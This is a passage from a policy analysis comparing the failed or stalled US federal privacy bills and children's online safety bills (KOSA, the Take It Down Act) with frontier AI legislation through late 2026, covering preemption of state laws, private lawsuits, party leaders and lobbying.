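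Cantwell considered private lawsuits essential. When she announced the APRA, she said a privacy law "must give consumers the ability to enforce that right" (Senate Commerce Committee's *Committee Chairs Cantwell, McMorris Rodgers Unveil Historic Draft Comprehensive Data Privacy Legislation*). Opponents expected lawyers to bring weak cases in the hope of a settlement. ITIF, a technology think tank that favors full preemption, predicted "unnecessary, baseless lawsuits" that would discourage new products (*Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills*, 2026). Companies had reason to worry about the cost, whatever the merits of the cases. Facebook had paid $650 million to settle a class action under an Illinois law on biometric data, such as face scans.

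Sponsors tried to compromise on individuals' right to sue. The ADPPA would have allowed people to sue only once two years had passed after enactment, and only after notifying the FTC or their state attorney general. The APRA dropped the delay but would still have given companies a chance to fix some violations before facing a court order.

| | ADPPA (2022) | APRA (2024) | SECURE Data Act (2026) |
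|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Both parties | Both parties | Republicans only |
| State laws | Override, with many exceptions | Override, with many exceptions | Broad override |
| Lawsuits by individuals | After two years | At once | None |
| Furthest stage | Committee approval, 53 to 2 | Subcommittee approval | Subcommittee hearing, by September 2026 |

### A Republican bill, and more state laws

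In February 2025 Guthrie set up a working group of Republicans to write a new bill. The group received more than 250 written responses and met more than 170 organizations, according to Workforce Bulletin's *One Nation, One Privacy Law*. John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced the resulting bill, the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413), on 21 April 2026. Its sponsors included Jay Obernolte, who was then working with Trahan on their AI draft.

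The bill is weaker than its predecessors on data minimization as well as enforcement. A company could collect whatever was reasonably necessary for the purposes it disclosed to users, so it could collect a great deal by listing broad purposes in its privacy policy. At a hearing on 3 June, Pallone said the override would stop Californians from deleting their data from all brokers in one step. Two Republicans also had doubts about how consent would work, and one, Kat Cammack of Florida, wanted companies to ask people before sharing any of their data (Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026)).

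LegiScan's *US HB8413* still listed the bill as pending in Energy and Commerce at the end of August. Quinlan's (2026) *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* reported that by late September Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP thought the chance of a comprehensive law that year was "vanishingly small". He named catastrophic AI risk as one of the competing priorities. Some narrower rules had better prospects because House negotiators had put privacy and data broker provisions in their children's online safety package.

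The lame duck session could in theory produce a deal, as some senators hoped it would for AI. Kerry thought a coming change of party control might push both sides to settle, but he noted that similar incentives had not been enough to pass the earlier privacy bills.

Meanwhile, the number of states with comprehensive privacy laws grew from five in August 2022 to 22 by June 2026. New laws in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama take effect in 2027, and a broader one in Vermont takes effect in 2028. Several states, including Virginia and Maryland, have also tightened their existing laws. The ADPPA would have replaced the first five laws and blocked most of the later ones, though Congress's failure to pass a federal law did not by itself cause this growth.

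State privacy laws make a federal deal harder mainly when they are strong. Kerry argues that each new state law adds to the difficulty, but most follow a common template with modest requirements, and a member of Congress from a state with a weak law has little to lose from a weak federal one. Guthrie, for example, supports a national override although his state, Kentucky, has a privacy law. Colorado has a stronger law, and its attorney general, Phil Weiser, was willing to accept federal preemption if the federal protections were at least as strong as his state's.

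States had passed three frontier AI laws by late 2026, which put frontier AI at about the stage privacy had reached shortly before the ADPPA. The privacy record suggests that a federal override of state laws would become harder to pass if later AI laws are stricter than the first three, and less so if states mostly copy those three.

### Who lobbied on the privacy bills

Most of the evidence of lobbying on these bills comes from letters and public statements. Microsoft welcomed the APRA. Advertising groups said it would "eviscerate" their business (MediaPost's *House Committee Cancels Privacy Bill Markup*). The Chamber of Commerce called the markup's cancellation an opportunity to improve the language on preemption and lawsuits, and asked for a law like those in Texas and Virginia (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *APRA Markup Cancelation Is an Opportunity to Get Privacy Right* (2024)).

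Two years later the Chamber got nearly what it had asked for. *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) endorsed the Republican bill. Pallone complained that Republicans had assembled the bill from state laws "pushed by Big Tech". If he is right, companies influenced the federal text by first winning in state legislatures, and federal lobbying totals would not include what they spent there.

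Industry opposition probably helped stop the APRA. Business groups liked the SECURE Data Act best of the three bills, but it has made the least progress and has not advanced past a hearing. Industry support was also not enough to pass AI preemption. The government of California ran the most successful lobbying campaign against a privacy bill.

### Which obstacles recur in frontier AI

| Possible obstacle | Privacy bills | Frontier AI bills |
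|---|---|---|
| State laws | Central in 2022 and still disputed in 2026 | Nothing to override before 2025; a major dispute afterwards |
| Party leaders | Pelosi, then reportedly Johnson and Scalise, blocked bills | House leaders did not want a safety bill |
| Committee chairs | House chairs sponsored the 2022 and 2024 bills | No known markup of a bill aimed at frontier developers |
| President | Biden asked for a law in 2023 | Biden wanted a law; Trump preferred voluntary controls |
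| Competition with China | No sign that it stopped the 2022 or 2024 bill | A common argument against regulation |
| Low priority for voters | Yes | Yes, though less so by late 2026 |
| Unfamiliar technology | No | Yes |

Frontier AI bills stopped because no committee chair scheduled a markup. Privacy bills twice had a willing chair in the House, but party leaders still blocked them. Pallone got his bill through committee almost unanimously, and the Speaker, from his own party, kept it off the floor. McMorris Rodgers could not hold a markup of her bill once her party's leaders objected. Johnson and Scalise could have stopped Guthrie in the same way if he had wanted to advance the FRONTIER Act in 2026.

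Cantwell's own privacy bill would have overridden only weaker state laws, but it never became law. The Hawley-Blumenthal AI testing bill also would have left stronger state laws in place, and it was not enacted either.

Competition with China does not explain why Congress failed to pass a privacy law. The ADPPA would have required companies to disclose whether they made people's data accessible to China, so its sponsors treated China as a reason for new rules. Guthrie made the opposite argument at the June 2026 hearing on the SECURE Data Act. "We're not competing with Europe to regulate. We're competing with China to innovate," he said, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). By then two privacy bills had already failed for other reasons. The China argument may still have hurt AI bills, but Congress had already failed to regulate the same companies without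 it.

Technical novelty is an even weaker explanation. Members had decades to learn about privacy and a growing number of state laws to copy. Kerry called preemption and lawsuits "endgame issues", for which existing laws offer plenty of model language and only political choices remain. More forums and briefings on AI might not have produced a law either. The dispute over who should run AI safety tests was also largely political, since it concerned how far to trust companies and the government.

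A frontier AI law should be easier to pass than a privacy law for two reasons. A privacy law affects almost every large business in the country, whereas the heaviest duties in the FRONTIER Act would fall on a handful of developers. Most frontier AI bills also rely on government penalties, which avoids the dispute over private lawsuits, although the liability rules in the SAFE AI Act could revive it.

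## Comparison with children's online safety bills

Parents have pressed Congress hard for a law on children's online safety, whereas few voters pressed for one on privacy. Grieving families lobbied for the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), members of both parties sponsored it, and the Senate passed it almost unanimously, yet it had not become law by early December 2026. KOSA is therefore a good test of whether frontier AI bills failed because too few voters cared about them.

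Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn first introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2022, after five subcommittee hearings on how social media companies treated children. Both later wrote frontier AI proposals.

### The duty of care

KOSA's central provision is a duty of care that would require social media, online game, messaging and video streaming platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to minors. The harms include eating disorders, depression and anxiety, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Platforms would also have to turn on their strongest privacy settings for minors by default, give parents more control and undergo independent audits, according to Blackburn's office in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage* (2026).

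Suppose an app's algorithm keeps showing extreme diet videos to a 14-year-old. Under the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the FTC could argue that the company should have foreseen the danger and changed how the algorithm chose videos. The company could answer that it had already taken reasonable steps.

Critics on the right thought this would lead to censorship. Rand Paul called the bill a "Pandora's box of unintended consequences" in a July 2024 speech (Congressional Record, *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024*, 2024). David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said it would let the government define protected speech as dangerous to minors (Liu, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, 2026).

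Some on the left feared that their opponents would use the same power. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, warned that officials could use the bill against LGBTQ+ young people, and said Trump's FTC made him more worried (Office of Senator Edward Markey, *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026)). Other opponents of the bill expected platforms to remove lawful posts about being gay or eating healthily rather than risk a fine, and to check everyone's age, perhaps with identity documents or face scans.

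The sponsors tried to answer the first objection in 2025 with a provision barring the government from enforcing the duty based on users' protected speech, according to EDUCAUSE's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act*. Companies could still delete too much out of caution.

Like the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the draft that Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz negotiated in September 2026 included a duty of care, which would have applied to frontier developers. A duty to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon raises fewer free-speech problems than a duty concerning posts that make teenagers anxious. But both bills left open who would decide what counts as reasonable. John Perrino of the Internet Society, who had followed KOSA for five years without taking a side, pointed out that the answer could change with each administration.

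### The Senate vote and the House's refusal

In July 2024, Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Paul were blocking KOSA from passing by unanimous consent, according to Communications Daily's *Wyden and Paul Maintain Roadblock Against Schumer on Kids’ Bill* (2024). Paul said Schumer was free to bring it to the floor, and Schumer did. On 30 July the Senate passed KOSA together with a children's privacy bill by 91 to 3, with Paul, Wyden and Mike Lee voting no. Schumer never gave floor time in this way to an AI safety bill.

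The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its own version that September, after cutting the list of mental health conditions from the duty of care. The change did not satisfy House leaders. In December the Senate sponsors revised the text again with help from the social media company X, whose owner, Elon Musk, endorsed it. Speaker Mike Johnson still said that lawmakers had to be sure the duty would not "open the door for violations of free speech", according to The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*. He and Steve Scalise never scheduled a vote, and the bill lapsed in January 2025.

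Johnson's objection was enough to stop KOSA without a recorded vote. The 60-vote rule cannot explain the bill's failure, since it had far more than 60 votes, and neither can presidential opposition, since Biden had urged the House to pass it. Johnson's objection may well have been sincere, as civil liberties groups that rarely agree with him made a similar one.

### The House's own package

Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced KOSA in May 2025, this time with the support of Thune, the new majority leader, as well as Schumer. On 5 March 2026 the Republican-led House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the KIDS Act, a package of twelve bills, on a party-line vote. The package included a version of KOSA without the duty of care.

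The KIDS Act would instead require platforms to have "reasonable policies" on certain harms, such as threats of violence, sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs. The company with the diet videos could probably comply without changing its algorithm.

The March version would also have overridden state laws on children's online safety. Feiner's *A leading kids safety bill has been poison pilled, supporters say* reported that when an earlier House draft appeared, some advocates called such an override worse than doing nothing. In June the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed to let states pass stricter laws and to hold platforms responsible for what they should know about a user's age as well as what they actually know. According to The Record, parents whose children had died played a pivotal role in the negotiations.

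The House passed the compromise on 29 June by 267 to 117. Leaders had suspended the rules, so it needed two-thirds of the votes cast, and it exceeded that threshold by eleven votes.

The argument over preemption continued after the compromise. Maria Cantwell said the House's wording would have blocked landmark lawsuits against social media companies in California, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Pallone insisted that states could still pass and enforce stronger laws. Even so, Guthrie had moved from a broad override of state laws to a federal minimum in less than four months. A dispute over state laws can evidently narrow quickly when the chair wants a bill. Guthrie never held a markup of the FRONTIER Act, so whether this would have happened with frontier AI is unknown.

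On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA, including its duty of care, by voice vote. Blackburn told the committee that the Senate "cannot and will not accept" the House version. The bill had 75 cosponsors, more than enough for cloture if they all voted for it. Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, who opposed the duty of care, told The Record that Thune might want to avoid the time that cloture takes.

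By 2 October Paul had blocked the bill in the Senate. *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt* (Ibrahim, 2026) defended his decision on free-speech grounds. Two weeks earlier, Paul had blocked John Kennedy's AI shutdown bill, saying that Congress needed to understand AI regulation better (Bolt, 2026, *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*). One senator's objection can hold up even a popular bill unless the majority leader gives it floor time.

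### Duties for chatbot companies

The Senate Commerce Committee also approved three bills on children and AI at its August markup, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Ted Cruz wrote the CHATBOT Act with the Democrats Brian Schatz and Adam Schiff and the Utah Republican John Curtis. It would require AI companies to get a parent's consent before a teenager opened an account. They would also have to make reasonable efforts to stop their chatbots from helping minors plan suicide, and refer suicidal users to crisis services. Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long a chatbot could retain its conversations with them. The third bill mainly ordered a study of AI toys.

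Cruz had called off a possible markup of AI bills a week earlier to focus on child safety. His committee was willing to impose binding duties on AI companies, including some that build frontier models, but had approved none to reduce catastrophic risk. Neither the novelty of the technology nor a general dislike of regulating AI can explain this difference. However, the chatbot bills were narrower, and Cruz had written one of them himself.

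Parents who had lost children held up pictures of them at a congressional hearing on children's online safety. Frontier AI bills have no equivalent group, because the disasters they are meant to prevent have mostly not happened.

### Child safety as payment for an override

In June 2026 the White House was negotiating a deal with Blackburn under which it would support KOSA, age verification, and a bill against unauthorized digital copies of people if Congress overrode some state AI laws, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). Free-speech groups objected, as did some children's advocates, who were uncomfortable with overriding state laws. White House officials disagreed among themselves about how much to override.

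The deal would have given Blackburn a stronger version of what she had sought in the 2025 moratorium talks. It was a threat to supporters of frontier safety duties because it would have traded an override of state AI laws for children's online safety rules instead of those duties. But Cantwell did not want to tie KOSA to "bad AI policy", and the House left any such override out of its children's package, according to Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval*. No deal had become law by early December.

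### What the companies did about KOSA

The technology industry was divided on KOSA, as it was on frontier AI. Microsoft, Snap and X endorsed the bill. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, campaigned against it.

The bill's sponsors blamed their opponents' money. Blackburn promised in August 2026 to pass KOSA "in spite of all the money that they have". Blumenthal and Cantwell said that House Republicans had diluted the bill under pressure from large technology companies (Casper, 2026, *Democratic Senators Oppose ‘Weak’ House Kids Online Safety Act*). These accusations come from one side of the dispute. Meta's lobbying spending rose in 2024, the year Johnson held KOSA back, but its reports do not show how much it spent on this bill.

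Companies had access to congressional leaders. Mark Zuckerberg had a meeting in Thune's office on 26 March 2026, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). The subject of the meeting is not public, and Thune had backed KOSA the year before.

Withrow drew the opposite conclusion to the sponsors', arguing that House leaders' willingness to defy popular anger at technology companies showed how extreme the duty of care was. In the June compromise, Guthrie agreed to stricter state laws and a tougher standard on users' ages, which he probably would not have done if companies had controlled the House bill. But the companies may have cared most about the duty of care, and the House did not move on that. The evidence better fits an industry that could reinforce a leader's existing objection than one that could dictate a bill.

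### The Take It Down Act

While KOSA stalled, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including AI-generated fakes. Cruz and Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024. Its best-known supporter was Elliston Berry, a Texas girl who was 14 when a classmate used AI to turn her photographs into fake nudes and shared them on Snapchat. Her family spent about nine months trying to get them removed.

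The act makes publishing such an image a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, or up to three if the victim is a minor. It also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find copies. Platforms had a year to set up a removal process, and the FTC enforces the requirement.

The platforms' duty is narrow because it begins with a complaint. A company has to judge a request about a specific image, which many large platforms were already doing under their own rules. It does not have to predict which of its features will harm someone or redesign its product. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Snap and TikTok all supported the bill.

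The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in December 2024, but the House did not act before that Congress ended. The Senate passed it again on 13 February 2025. First Lady Melania Trump met with Berry and other victims at the Capitol on 3 March, and President Trump told Congress the next day that he looked forward to signing the bill. The House committee approved it by 49 to 1 on 8 April, the House passed it by 409 to 2 on 28 April, and Trump signed it on 19 May.

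The First Lady's support made it awkward for Republicans to vote against the bill and probably sped up its passage. But her support could not have first persuaded House leaders, because they had put the bill in the first version of the December 2024 spending package before she campaigned for it.

Civil liberties groups also objected to this bill. They said 48 hours was too little time to check a complaint, so platforms would delete lawful pictures, and that the bill had no penalty for false requests. Trump added to their worry when he joked that he would use the law himself because nobody was treated worse online. Leaders went ahead anyway. The bill was easier to defend legally than KOSA because several state courts had already upheld laws against publishing intimate images without consent, whereas KOSA's duty would cover much ordinary lawful speech.

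### The three cases together

The table compares the two bills with frontier AI bills as of early December 2026. It uses the FRONTIER Act as the main example.

| | Take It Down Act | Kids Online Safety Act | Frontier AI bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic victims | Yes, mostly women and girls | Yes, children who died or came to harm | Few so far; most of the feared harm is in the future |
| Breadth of duty | Narrow: remove an image after a request | Broad: prevent many foreseeable harms by design | Few companies, but many duties and a power to halt models |
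| Industry position | Major platforms in favor | Divided | Divided; Anthropic wanted a law but disputed its terms |
| Override of state laws | Not an issue | Disputed, then narrowed in the House | Disputed; gone from the main bills by December 2026 |
| President | Trump and the First Lady in favor | Biden in favor; Trump's White House wanted an override of state AI laws in return | Biden in favor of a law in general; Trump preferred voluntary controls |
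| Furthest stage | Law, May 2025 | Passed the Senate in 2024; a weaker version passed the House in 2026 | Referral to committee |

Both bills had sympathetic victims, so their presence cannot explain why the first passed and the second did not. It may help explain why KOSA got so much further than any frontier AI bill. Maurine Molak, whose 16-year-old son killed himself after cyberbullying, flew from Texas to Washington more than 20 times to talk to lawmakers. Parents like her kept KOSA alive through three Congresses and helped to change what the House wrote about state laws, but they could not get House leaders to accept the duty of care.

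KOSA is thus evidence that low salience does not fully explain the lack of a frontier AI law. If voters had cared as much about frontier AI as parents did about social media, a frontier bill would probably have had a markup, but the Speaker might still have blocked it. The comparison is imperfect because few people may have been ready to vote against a member over KOSA, even though Blumenthal cited "countless polls" showing public demand on the day of the Senate vote. A small, determined group can win a member's attention without seriously threatening the member's reelection.

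Three cases cannot show which of the other differences mattered most. The Take It Down Act and KOSA differ in the breadth of the duty, the industry's position, the override of state laws and the president's support. Even if each of these were a yes or no, there would be sixteen possible combinations, and the table covers only three cases. The differences are also connected. Companies found the Take It Down Act easier to support because it required little of them.

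Other tech bills rule out a few simple explanations. Congress passed the TikTok law over the company's fierce opposition, so a bill can pass without industry support. The children's privacy bill that accompanied KOSA in 2024 later passed the Senate on its own by unanimous consent, according to The Washington Times (2026), but it had not become law either. Even a modest bill that no senator blocks can therefore fail. But these cases are not independent, because the same few House leaders decided what happened to most of the bills.

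KOSA could still become law before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. It would then be an example of a bill that passed because of public pressure after almost five years, longer than Congress had spent on frontier AI.
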